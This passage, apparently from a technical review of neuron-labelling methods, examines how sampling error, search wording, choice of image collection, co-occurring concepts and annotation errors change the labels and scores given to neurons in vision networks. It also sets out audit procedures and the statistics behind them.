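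Neuron 49 shows the reassuring case. Its target rate for "bedroom" was 95.5% in one test and 95.8% in the other, far enough above the line for sampling error not to matter. (Its non-target rates, 55.9% and 36.1%, come from different lists of search words.)

A fixed 80% threshold is unreliable for any neuron whose true rate is close to it. With 150 pictures, a neuron that truly fires on 77% of target images has about a 22% chance of passing. Narrowing the 95% confidence interval to three percentage points either way would take roughly 750 pictures, several times what the team collected for most labels. Reporting the rate with its interval would be more useful than a pass/fail verdict.

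### Near-synonyms for one neuron

Some of the logic program's lower-ranked labels are near-synonyms of its first choice for the same neuron. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) also tested the second-ranked labels in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, and later papers from the group added others. In the next table, the counts for "road, automobile" and "closet, air_conditioning" are calculated from the published percentages.

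| Neuron | Search | Fired on | Target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | road, car | 83 of 84 | 98.8% |
| 51 | road, automobile | 311 of 336 | 92.6% |
| 51 | route, car | 289 of 312 | 92.6% |
| 48 | road | 167 of 167 | 100% |
| 48 | route | 172 of 172 | 100% |
| 19 | wardrobe, air_conditioning | 98 of 110 | 89.1% |
| 19 | closet, air_conditioning | 232 of 267 | 86.9% |
| 19 | wardrobe, closet | 209 of 263 | 79.5% |
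| 11 | river_water | 50 of 157 | 31.8% |
| 11 | river | 37 of 159 | 23.3% |

For neuron 51, changing "car" to "automobile" lowers the target rate by 6.2 points. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, so the difference may be real, but the wording may not be the cause. One search would supply 160 pictures for this step at the team's stated limit. The sets of 336 and 312 are about twice that size, which suggests the team combined two searches, one for each word. If so, many of those pictures show a road without a car or a car without a road, and the test was harder than the one with "road, car".

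Neuron 48 fired on every picture for both "road" and "route", presumably including some maps among the "route" results. It also fires on 77% to 81% of the non-target images, so, like neuron 43, it would probably pass the test for almost any word.

The wording of the search changes the pass or fail result only for neuron 19. Two of its three labels pass, but "wardrobe, closet" falls two pictures short. A researcher who had tried that phrase first would have rejected a label that passes with a slightly different search.

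### Repeats that aren't independent

The error-margin tables list both "mountain and bushes" and "mountain and bush" for neuron 16. Both have a target rate of 87.037%, and their non-target rates match to three decimal places at all four thresholds. Two separate sets of 108 pictures would have the same target rate only about 8% of the time, even if the neuron responded equally well to both, and the matching non-target rates make a coincidence far less likely. Either Google returned the same pictures for both phrases or Dalal and colleagues used one set twice, so the second row is not an independent check on the first.

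In the 2023 paper, at least eight neurons have the same label ranked first and second, with a separate result listed for each rank. For seven of the eight, both counts rise by exactly one from the first result to the second, and for the eighth they stay the same. "Cross_walk" goes from 165 of 186 pictures to 166 of 187, "fire_escape" from 99 of 162 to 100 of 163, and "sideboard" from 21 of 100 to 22 of 101. This looks like a counting slip on a single set of pictures, so the close agreement is no evidence that a new search would give the same rate.

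### Testing a label with several phrasings

A researcher can turn these accidental comparisons into a deliberate check:

1. Write down three to five phrasings before running the network on any pictures, including a regional variant and one that adds a broader term or a setting.
2. Download the same number of pictures for each phrasing from the same search engine on the same day.
3. Look for duplicates across the phrasings, including resized and cropped copies. Move every picture that more than one phrasing found into a separate group, and report how many there are.
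4. Report the number of remaining pictures and the target rate for each phrasing, along with the threshold.
5. Compare the spread between the target rates with the spread that sampling error would produce.

The first step prevents a researcher from trying phrasings until one passes. A neuron with a true rate of 77% has a 22% chance of passing with one set of 150 pictures, but a 63% chance of passing with at least one of four sets. The third step matters because phrasings automatically agree on any pictures they share.

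For the last step, let nᵢ be the number of pictures for phrasing i, rᵢ its target rate, and r the rate over all the pictures together. Then calculate

X² = Σ nᵢ(rᵢ − r)² / [r(1 − r)].

If the phrasings differ only by chance, X² follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of phrasings minus one. With four phrasings, X² would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time.

Here is an example with invented numbers for a "crosswalk" neuron, at a threshold of 20% of its maximum activation.

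| Phrasing (invented data) | Pictures after removing duplicates | Fired on | Target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 150 | 126 | 84% |
| zebra crossing | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| pedestrian crossing | 150 | 117 | 78% |
| crossing the street | 150 | 93 | 62% |
| All four | 600 | 456 | 76% |

The rates for the four phrasings have a standard deviation of 9.7 points, while sampling error alone would produce about 3.5. X² is 23, far above the limit of 7.8 for four phrasings, so the phrasing clearly matters. Without "crossing the street", X² is 1.8, well below the limit of 6.0 for three phrasings, so there is no detectable difference among the other three. Their combined rate is 80.7%.

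The label passes the 80% line without the fourth phrasing, but dropping that phrasing is justified only if its low rate comes from false annotations. People also cross streets where there is no crosswalk, so some of the pictures may not show one. If the neuron fires on 81% of real crosswalks and 20% of other pictures, a purity of 69% would produce the 62% rate. Alternatively, every picture may show a crosswalk, and the neuron may miss the ones that pedestrians partly cover. Somebody has to look at the pictures to find out which explanation is right.

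The same calculation on the Kansas State figures gives 4.6 for neuron 51's three phrasings and 7.9 for neuron 19. A value above 4.6 would occur by chance about 10% of the time, and one above 7.9 about 2% of the time. This is some evidence that wording affected the result for neuron 19, but not much for neuron 51. Both figures are approximate because there may be duplicates.

If the sets are small, a small X² is only weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter. With 20 pictures per phrasing and the same four target rates as in the invented example, X² would be only about 3, and the problem with "crossing the street" would go unnoticed.

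### Agreement between phrasings can mislead

Even with large samples, the image sets from all the phrasings may share a fault. If the search engine ranks sunny, professional photographs highly, it will probably return them for "zebra crossing" as well as for "crosswalk", and a neuron that doesn't respond to crosswalks at night will score well on both sets. Translated queries can find images on websites that English queries don't reach, as they did for ImageNet, but the same engine still ranks the results. Using a second engine helps if it ranks pictures differently, though its results may still share the skews in gender or age described earlier.

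Agreement between synonymous queries also can't show that the label names what the neuron responds to. A neuron that responds to streets would have a high target rate for every synonym of "crosswalk", just as a bedroom neuron would pass the test for "night table" and "pillow".

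## How much does the choice of images change the result?

The images in a collection can share a fault even when they are perfectly annotated, and the choice of images alone can change a neuron's label. When one team labelled the same neurons with two standard collections, about half of the neurons got very different labels.

### One network, two collections

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, took a network trained to sort photographs into the 365 scene types of a collection called Places365. They explained it once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal, both of which are parts of Broden. They did this with three methods:

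- A simple baseline predicts the network's answer for a picture from a weighted list of the objects annotated in it.
- Network Dissection gives each neuron the concept with the highest IoU.
- TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) treats the activations of a whole layer as a point in space and finds the direction that best separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it.

With ADE20K, the baseline explained hockey arenas by "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard". With Pascal, it explained them by "plaything" and "road", and its explanation of cornfields included "dog".

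Network Dissection labelled 123 neurons with both collections. The main text counts 60 of them as having very different labels and the appendix counts 69, so the share is 49% or 56%. Here are some examples, with the IoU of each label:

| Neuron | ADE20K | Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 465 | crosswalk (0.097) | road (0.047) |
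| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV monitor (0.086) |

The labels for neurons 9 and 386 differ only in wording. Neuron 257 is harder to explain, because ADE20K does have annotations for buses. A shortage of buses can't be the whole explanation, since neuron 386 gets the label "autobus" in ADE20K even though it matches Pascal's buses less well than neuron 257 does. Perhaps ADE20K's buses look different, or perhaps ADE20K contains other things that activate neuron 257 more than buses do, and these fill the top 0.5% of activations that Network Dissection looks at.

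The label "pool table" is suspicious too. Seven of the 123 neurons get it with ADE20K, but with Pascal those seven get seven different labels, including "airplane" and "food".

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, could produce such disagreements if each collection reveals a different one. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked the 69 neurons and found only seven whose two labels both had an IoU above 0.04, the method's usual cutoff. They concluded that polysemantic neurons don't explain the result. But this check can miss rare concepts. A neuron's marked region is 0.5% of the pixels, so a concept that fills less than about 0.02% of a collection's pixels can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if the region covers every instance of it.

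For TCAV, the team used 32 concepts with a base rate above 1% and compared the direction learned from ADE20K with the one learned from Pascal. Their cosine similarity averaged about 0.08, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The directions still detected their concepts well within their own collections, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88.

This is weaker evidence than the neuron labels, because a layer with 512 neurons has many directions that separate the same pictures. Two of them can work equally well and still be almost at right angles. The paper doesn't report how similar the directions are when they come from two halves of ADE20K, which would be a useful comparison. Even those directions would probably differ somewhat. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that results of related methods on film reviews varied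 with the random examples in each run. It gives a fit of a/N + b for the variance of one score, where N is the number of examples per concept.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that such explanations hold only for images like those in the collection used to produce them. They recommend using a collection with a distribution similar to that of the network's training data, but acknowledge that few annotated collections are available.

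They also suggest measuring the mismatch by retraining only the network's last layer on each collection to reproduce the original network's answers. The retrained version agreed with the original on 75.7% of ADE20K images and 63.7% of Pascal images, so ADE20K seems closer to Places365. A bird network tested the same way on CUB, the collection it was trained on, reached 89.3%. Part of the gap between ADE20K and Pascal may come from size, since Pascal has half as many images for learning 365 scene types.

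### A bird network with a pool-table neuron

The original experiment covers one scene network. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a more extreme mismatch, in which the researchers used ADE20K to label the neurons of a network trained to recognise bird species in CUB. The labels for the highest activations included "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car" (IoU 0.22), which have nothing to do with telling birds apart.

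In one study, 100 participants rated such labels from 1 to 5. The ADE20K labels scored 3.17 for how well the concepts matched the activated regions, close to the 3.32 for labels made with bird pictures. For relevance to the task, the ADE20K labels scored only 1.51, while the bird-picture labels scored 4.30. The ADE20K labels therefore described the neurons' behaviour on ADE20K reasonably well, but that behaviour had little relevance to the task.

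The appendix also has results for 50 neurons of a Places365 network on several collections. The method divides each neuron's activations into five ranges and describes each range with up to three concepts. For the highest range, the average IoU with human annotations was as follows:

| Collection | Average IoU |
|---|---|
| ADE20K, with 847 concept names | 0.098 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.078 |
| Pascal-Context, with 459 concept names | 0.077 |
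| Mapillary Vistas (street scenes) | 0.053 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 0.050 |

The same neurons look about twice as easy to describe with ADE20K as with Cityscapes. This makes sense for a scene network, because a neuron that responds to beds has nothing to respond to in street images. The two datasets also use different lists of concept names, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the images and how much from the vocabulary.

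### The same neuron with fewer dogs

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in base rates explain much of what they found. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. To see what this does by itself, take an invented neuron that fires on 90% of the pictures with a dog and 5% of the pictures without one, at a threshold of 20% of its maximum activation. The earlier formula gives the match rate, and with the same symbols

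IoU = b·t / (b + (1 − b)·n).

| | Dogs in half the pictures | Dogs in 12.0% (Pascal) | Dogs in 0.5% (ADE20K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Non-target rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Match rate | 95% | 71% | 8% |
| IoU | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Correlation | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

The neuron behaves the same way in all three columns, and every annotation is correct. As with the "buffet" neuron, each match rate applies only to the mix of images it was measured on. The same is true of IoU and correlation.

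The base rate can also change which label a neuron gets. Suppose that 20% of ADE20K's pictures show grass, and that the neuron fires on 12% of those. It fires on 5.4% of all pictures, so the IoU for "grass" is 0.10. That is higher than the 0.08 for "dog", so the neuron is labelled "grass" even though it fires on nearly every picture of a dog and on few pictures of grass. Network Dissection counts pixels rather than pictures, but rare concepts are at the same disadvantage.

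This problem is fairly easy to correct. If a researcher publishes the target rate, the non-target rate and the threshold, anyone can calculate the match rate for the base rate they care about. The calculation assumes that the target and non-target rates are the same for the new pictures.

### Crosswalks and traffic lights

The rates may not hold for an image set where two objects usually appear together. Suppose crosswalks and traffic lights appear in exactly the same pictures. The annotations for "crosswalk" and "traffic light" are then identical, so any formula gives both labels the same score and can't show which of the two the neuron responds to.

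When two objects usually appear together, a few pictures of one without the other lower a wrong label's score only slightly. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 pictures, 100 show both a crosswalk and a traffic light, four show only a crosswalk and four show only a traffic light. A neuron that fires on every traffic light and on nothing else has an IoU of 1.00 for "traffic light" and 100/108, or 0.93, for "crosswalk", so both labels look excellent. Ten times as many pictures with the same mix would leave the wrong label at 0.93, but adding 50 pictures with only a crosswalk and 50 with only a traffic light to the original set would lower it to 0.48.

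Pairs of concepts that often appear in the same pictures are common in ADE20K. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* compares neuron labels based on human annotations with labels based on a model's annotations of the same pictures. The two versions often disagreed in the highest activation range. In that range, 8% of all concepts belonged to mismatched pairs that appear together in more than 75% of the activating pictures, and another 17% belonged to pairs that appear together in more than half. One of the paper's examples is "traffic light" and "road".

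Collections also differ in which things appear together in their images. In Pascal, pictures of bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, whereas ADE20K shows whole bedrooms. A researcher using Pascal could therefore mistake a neuron that responds to sleeping cats for a bedroom neuron, but would be unlikely to do so with ADE20K.

Ramaswamy and colleagues' advice to match the training data doesn't solve this problem. If crosswalks and traffic lights nearly always appeared together in training, they will appear together just as often in a matched test set.

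### Easy non-target images

The pictures without the concept matter as much as the pictures with it. Take a neuron labelled "crosswalk" that fires, again at 20% of its maximum, on 90% of crosswalks, 60% of streets without a crosswalk and 2% of indoor scenes. It is really a street neuron with some preference for crosswalks. Its measured quality depends on how many of the non-target images are streets:

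| Streets among the non-target images | Non-target rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 8% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.65 |

The AUC here uses only whether the neuron fired. "Crosswalk" looks like a very good label when the non-target images are kitchens and bathrooms, but a poor one when they are empty streets. AUC doesn't change with the base rate, which makes it attractive for rare concepts, but it can still be inflated by non-target images that are easy to tell apart from the target.

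Using only the hardest non-target images would also be misleading, because a non-target rate of 60% overstates how often the label would be wrong on an ordinary mix of photographs. Reporting separate rates for streets and for everything else is more informative, since readers can then combine the two in whatever proportion suits them.

### Top-and-random sampling

People sometimes choose test images by the neuron's activations, because annotating a whole collection is expensive and a random sample may contain hardly any images on which the neuron fires. For their top-and-random samples, Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of the neuron's activations and 25 at random.

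With these samples, correlation failed the Extra Labels test, which it had passed almost perfectly on full image sets.

A label that is too broad can score much higher on a top-and-random sample than on the full image set. Suppose that a set of 50,000 pictures includes 500 that show crosswalks and 4,500 that show streets without one, and that a neuron fires on exactly the 500 crosswalk pictures. On the full set, the correlation is 1.00 for "crosswalk" and 0.30 for "street". In a sample of 25 top pictures and 25 random ones, all the top pictures show crosswalks, and therefore streets. The random pictures will typically include about two other streets and no crosswalks. If they include exactly two, the correlation for "street" is 0.92.

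The sample contains very few of the pictures that could show that the label "street" is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that overloading the sample with strong activations makes correlation behave more like the match rate, which can't detect labels that are too broad. They think this is also why some published descriptions of language-model neurons had very high top-and-random correlations but fairly low F1 scores.

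In one test on neurons with known concepts, the correlation averaged 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling, where 1 is perfect. Better ways to reduce annotation include importance sampling, which favours some images but weights them to correct for this.

### How much of the variation is chance?

Even two random samples from the same source will give somewhat different scores. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits for this kind of error. For AUC, with S images and a base rate b, the measured value is within

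√[ln(2/δ) / (2b(1 − b)S)]

of the true one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 50,000 images and 95% confidence, this gives 0.02 at a base rate of 10% and 0.19 at a base rate of 0.1%. If the researcher is choosing among 1,000 candidate concepts and wants the guarantee to cover all of them, the second figure rises to 0.33. These are worst-case limits, and the actual error will usually be smaller.

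Yan and colleagues also simulated a neuron and a concept found in 0.1% of images. AUC and the target rate, which they call recall, had much larger errors than the match rate and IoU. That ranking is a little misleading because the true match rate is only 1.8%, compared with 90% for the target rate, so its errors tend to be smaller in percentage points. With 50,000 images, the standard errors would be about 4 points for the target rate and 0.3 points for the match rate, which are 5% and 15% of the true values.

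One study measured how stable a neuron's label is by drawing images at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size. It repeated this 100 times and recorded the winning label each time. Each neuron got a short list of labels that together won at least 95 of the 100 rounds. On a network trained on ImageNet, the lists from Network Dissection were more stable than those from CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect also tended to give abstract words such as "fostering".

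Resampling is a sensible check that takes little computation, but it wouldn't have revealed the disagreement between ADE20K and Pascal, because the new sets contain only ADE20K pictures. If no picture in the original set has a crosswalk without a traffic light, none of the 100 new sets will have one either. The error limits have the same limitation, since they assume that the images are a random sample of the kind of picture the label is meant to describe.

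### Small changes to the pictures themselves

Labels can change even when the collection stays the same. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise to the test images, too faint for people to notice. They then labelled the neurons again with Network Dissection and with MILAN, a method that writes a phrase about the pictures that activate a neuron most. These are the shares of neurons in a late layer of a scene network whose label changed:

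| Noise (standard deviation, with pixel values from 0 to 1) | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The 28% in the abstract is for MILAN, and Network Dissection is far less sensitive at the same noise level. MILAN's figures may also include some harmless rewording. The team counted a description as changed when a text-similarity score fell below a cutoff, set so that false alarms and misses were equally common. For Network Dissection, any change in the top-scoring label counts, so a neuron with two almost equally good labels can switch between them after a tiny shift in activation.

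Deliberate changes had a much larger effect than random noise. Srivastava and colleagues could change the Network Dissection labels of more than 80% of neurons in the later layers by altering less than 10% of the images. One neuron's label changed from "bus" to "bed". Labels for colours and textures held up better than labels for objects and scenes. This is a risk for an auditor who tests a company's network on images supplied by that company, because inspecting the images by eye wouldn't reveal the changes.

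The choice of test data can also change the result for text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons of the language model BERT. With questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. With Wikipedia passages, it seemed to respond to historical events or sentences that begin with a date. With novels, the top sentences had characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across four collections of text, the neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Some links between neurons and words held up in all four, so the team advises testing on several collections rather than giving up on labels.

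### Error or limit of scope?

One reasonable defence of labels that depend on the image set is that a neuron label may be meant only for a stated kind of picture, so its failure elsewhere is a limit of scope and not an error. A network that sorts street photographs will never be given a picture of a pool table, so nobody needs to know how its neurons respond to one. Ramaswamy and colleagues' conclusion that explanations apply to images like those used to produce them is compatible with this view. The tie between "crosswalk" and "traffic light" is also harmless on this view, because both labels correctly predict when the neuron will fire as long as crosswalks and traffic lights always appear together.

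The defence works only if researchers say which pictures they mean and test on a fair sample of them. Naming ADE20K isn't enough, because its contents are not a kind of picture that a user of the network would recognise. A label limited to certain pictures is also less useful for finding hidden faults, one of the main reasons for labelling neurons.

Yan and colleagues give the example of a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. People believe that one of its neurons responds to cloudy areas in the lungs, but it responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its X-rays. If most of the pneumonia cases came from that hospital, the label "cloudy lungs" would score well on a test set that matched the training data, but it would mislead a doctor elsewhere who trusted it. The test set needs many more marked X-rays of healthy lungs and unmarked X-rays of cloudy lungs than the training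 data would supply to catch this error.

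## How should people audit the annotations, and how much checking is enough?

Someone has to look at the pictures to find out whether a search for "cross_walk" returned crosswalks and how many of the non-target images also contain them. In an audit, people judge a random sample of the test images against a written definition, without knowing the recorded annotations or the neuron's activations. This takes about an hour for a few hundred pictures. It is much harder when the concept is rare and the set is large, because a random sample then contains very few images that show the concept.

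### A crosswalk audit from start to finish

1. Write down what counts, for instance "a marked place for pedestrians to cross a road, with at least part of the painted marking visible". The definition also has to settle awkward cases, such as drawings, or a crossing sign with no crossing in view.
2. Have two people try the definition on 20 or 30 pictures and fix whatever they disagreed about. Leave these pictures out of the result.
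3. Take one random sample of the target images and another of the non-target images, and shuffle them together.
4. Have two people, working separately, answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" for every picture.
5. Measure how well they agree before they compare notes.
6. Let a third person decide the pictures on which they differ. Some will stay unclear, so report purity twice, once counting these as crosswalks and once not.

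Shuffling avoids the leading question that ImageNet's workers faced when they saw a grid of candidates for a single class. Hiding the activations prevents mistakes that favour the neuron label, since a rater who knows that the neuron fired on a gloomy street will look harder for a crosswalk there.

Raw agreement is a poor measure when nearly every picture gets the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

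κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters judge 100 target images. Both answer yes for 80 and no for 8, only the first answers yes for 7, and only the second answers yes for 5. They agree on 88% of the images. But the first answers yes 87% of the time and the second 85%, so they would agree on 0.87 × 0.85 + 0.13 × 0.15 = 76% by chance, and kappa is only 0.50. If each had answered yes half the time, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. Comparing kappas from samples with very different base rates therefore makes little sense.

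A low kappa often means the definition needs work. Raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong if they make the same mistake, such as labelling kayaks as canoes.

### How many pictures?

For a 95% confidence interval that extends a given margin either way, the number of pictures needed is roughly

1.96² × purity × (1 − purity) / margin².

| Purity | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
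|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 138 | 864 |
| 70% | 81 | 323 | 2,017 |
| 50% | 96 | 384 | 2,401 |

These numbers are for a very large set. With only 186 target images, as in the "cross_walk" test, checking 80 is enough to estimate a purity near 90% within five points. But at ten seconds an image, one person can check all 186 in about half an hour, which eliminates sampling error.

If an audit finds no errors in n pictures, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An audit that finds no errors in 138 pictures could therefore miss an error rate as high as 2.2%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 pictures without an error.

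The decision determines how precisely an audit must estimate purity, the share of pictures that match their label. Neuron 1 fired on 165 of the 186 "cross_walk" pictures at a threshold of zero, and the Kansas State rule requires it to fire on at least 80%. Even if every wrong picture made the neuron fire, which is the worst case for the neuron label, it would still fire on at least 80% of the real crosswalks as long as purity was at least 57%. If 25 of 30 randomly chosen pictures showed crosswalks, the 95% interval for purity would start at about 65%, which is above 57%, so no more checking would be needed for this decision.

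Estimating the match rate takes more checking. Neuron 1 also fired on roughly 193 held-out pictures from other searches, and some of them may show crosswalks. Checking a random 65 of these pictures would be enough to estimate the share that do within about ten percentage points.

### Correcting the score of neuron 1

Once purity is known, the earlier formula for the measured target rate can be turned round:

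corrected target rate = [measured target rate − (1 − purity) × non-target rate] / purity.

Dalal and colleagues measured a target rate of 88.7% and a non-target rate of 28.9% for "cross_walk". They didn't measure purity, so the values below are assumptions.

| Assumed purity | Corrected target rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 89% |
| 95% | 92% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 85% | 99% |
| 70% | 114% |

A neuron can't fire on 114% of crosswalks. Chance doesn't explain this, because even the bottom of the 95% interval for the measured rate, which is about 84%, gives a result of 108%. Either purity was higher than 70%, or the formula's assumption that annotation errors are independent of the activation is wrong, perhaps because the mislabelled pictures were street scenes that activate the neuron.

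Auditing the individual pictures removes the need to assume how often the neuron fires on the wrong ones. Suppose the raters find that 160 of the 186 pictures show a crosswalk, 20 don't and 6 are unclear, and the neuron fired on 152, 10 and 3 of these, respectively. Its target rate is then 152/160 = 95%, or 155/166 = 93% if the unclear pictures count as crosswalks. With the same purity of 86%, the formula would have given 98%, because it assumes that the neuron fires on 29% of the wrong pictures, when it fired on half of them. It is therefore better to count directly when the verdict for each picture is available, and to use the formula only when the purity is all that is known.

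### Missing annotations in a large set

The same approach works badly for missing annotations of rare concepts. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 images show crosswalks, but the record lists only 250 of them. The other 250 are scattered among the 49,750 images not listed as showing crosswalks. A random sample of 138 of those images has a 50% chance of containing none of the missed ones, so an audit could easily find no errors even though half of the crosswalk images are missing from the record.

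It helps to draw a separate sample from the images that make the neuron fire but aren't labelled as the target, still without telling the raters which images these are. Suppose the neuron fires, at 20% of its maximum activation, on all 500 images with crosswalks and on 250 without, but the labels mark only 250 of the crosswalks. The measured match rate is then 250/750, or 33%. If raters check 100 of the 500 supposed mistakes, they will find crosswalks in about half, which raises the estimated match rate to about 67%, with a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 73%.

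But this only finds the errors that count against the neuron. If there were another 100 unrecorded crosswalks on which it didn't fire, the raters would never see them, and the target rate would stay too high. To correct the target rate as well, somebody has to search the more than 49,000 pictures on which the neuron didn't fire for unrecorded crosswalks.

### Using a model to choose the pictures

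In *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026), Oikarinen and three colleagues wanted to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activations and a concept using only new human judgements. Asking three paid raters about each of 50,000 images would cost about $600 per neuron label.

Most of that money would go on pictures that hardly affect the result. The correlation is the average, over all images, of the standardised activation times the standardised annotation (each value minus the list's mean, divided by its standard deviation). A crosswalk image that strongly activates the neuron contributes a lot to this average, while an ordinary kitchen contributes almost nothing. Ideally, each image's chance of being picked would be proportional to the size of its product, but calculating that product requires annotations that the raters haven't supplied yet. The team therefore used guesses from SigLIP,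 a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. It made 20% of the picks purely at random so that every image had some chance of selection.

Picking images this way would distort the score if every image counted equally, as in the top-and-random samples described earlier. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each image by its probability of being picked under random sampling, divided by the probability actually used.

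As a simplified example of the weights, suppose a model flags 500 of 50,000 pictures as probable crosswalks, and a researcher samples 80 of the flagged pictures and 20 from the whole set. Compared with random sampling, each flagged picture is about 80 times as likely to appear, so it counts as 1/80 of a picture. Each of the others is a fifth as likely, so it counts as five. If 60 of the sampled flagged pictures show crosswalks and none of the others do, the estimated base rate is 60 × (1/80) / 100 = 0.75%.

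If one of the 20 other pictures also shows a crosswalk, the estimate jumps to 5.75%. The method is right on average over many samples, but a single estimate can be far off if the model fails to flag some crosswalks or if a careless rater mistakenly reports one in those 20 pictures.

The guidance therefore helps most when SigLIP already recognises the concept well. The team tested this on 2,048 neurons from ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet. They used ImageNet class names and broader categories as the concepts, with 180 images per neuron. The error below is the average gap between the estimated and true correlations, as a percentage of the true correlation.

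| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Error with random images | Error with guided images |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

At least poor guidance did no harm here. But SigLIP recognizes most of these ImageNet concepts very well, and far more neurons might fall in the top rows with a set of medical images. Researchers without a suitable model can choose images by the neuron's activation alone, which also beat random sampling by a wide margin, though a smaller one.

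### How often paid raters are wrong

To measure the raters' errors, the team took ten ResNet-50 neurons whose concepts were ImageNet classes or broader categories. For each neuron, nine Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 600 images. They saw 15 images at a time and selected the ones that showed the concept. About 23% of their answers disagreed with ImageNet's annotations.

In the study's 2025 version, Oikarinen and colleagues measured an annotation error rate of 13%, using five neurons with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard". Presumably some of the added concepts were harder. The difference in error rate matters a lot for a rare concept. In the earlier example with 500 crosswalks among 50,000 images, a perfect neuron's correlation falls to 0.21 when 13% of the annotations are wrong, and to 0.13 when 23% are wrong.

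The team required workers to have more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. But a task paid five cents and took about 15 seconds, or one second per picture. Fleiss's kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.395 for the workers and 0.774 for three of the researchers on a sample from the same test, so more careful raters would evidently help. The interface also had no "unclear" option, and the team suggests that allowing for ambiguous pictures could improve the test.

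There is a circularity in the 23%, which the team acknowledges. It assumes that ImageNet's annotations are correct and unambiguous, and they contain plenty of errors of their own. A worker who correctly spots a monitor in a "desktop computer" photograph counts as mistaken. If 5% of the annotations in the test were wrong, independently of the workers' mistakes, the workers' true error rate would be

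(0.23 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 20%,

and if 10% were wrong it would be 16%. If the workers and ImageNet tended to make the same mistakes, the true rate could instead be higher than 23%. The team tried to limit the problem by choosing classes that seemed less ambiguous. The same record also supplied the "true" correlations in these tests, so a small error means that an estimate is close to ImageNet's answer, which may not be the right one.

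### Pooling three ratings

The usual way to combine several ratings is a majority vote. If three raters are each wrong 23% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 13% of the time. With nine such raters, it is still wrong 3.5% of the time. At that error rate, if 1% of the images show a crosswalk, only about 22% of the images labelled "crosswalk" would contain one.

A majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. The team's alternative uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present. Write p for the probability before anyone has looked at the picture, η for the raters' error rate, m for the number of raters and k for the number who answered yes. Then

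P(present) = p(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [p(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − p)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ].

If crosswalks appear in 1% of images and two of three raters say a picture contains one, the first product is 0.01 × 0.77² × 0.23 = 0.00136 and the second is 0.99 × 0.23² × 0.77 = 0.0403. The probability that the picture contains a crosswalk is therefore 0.00136 / (0.00136 + 0.0403), or 3.3%, although a majority vote would label it as a crosswalk.

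| Yes answers out of three | p = 1%, η = 23% | p = 5%, η = 23% | p = 1%, η = 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 75% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 15% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.14% | 0.003% |

With the higher error rate, a unanimous yes is still more likely to be wrong than right for such a rare concept. The probabilities then replace the ones and zeros in the correlation formula, so a doubtful picture has a small weight instead of full weight or none.

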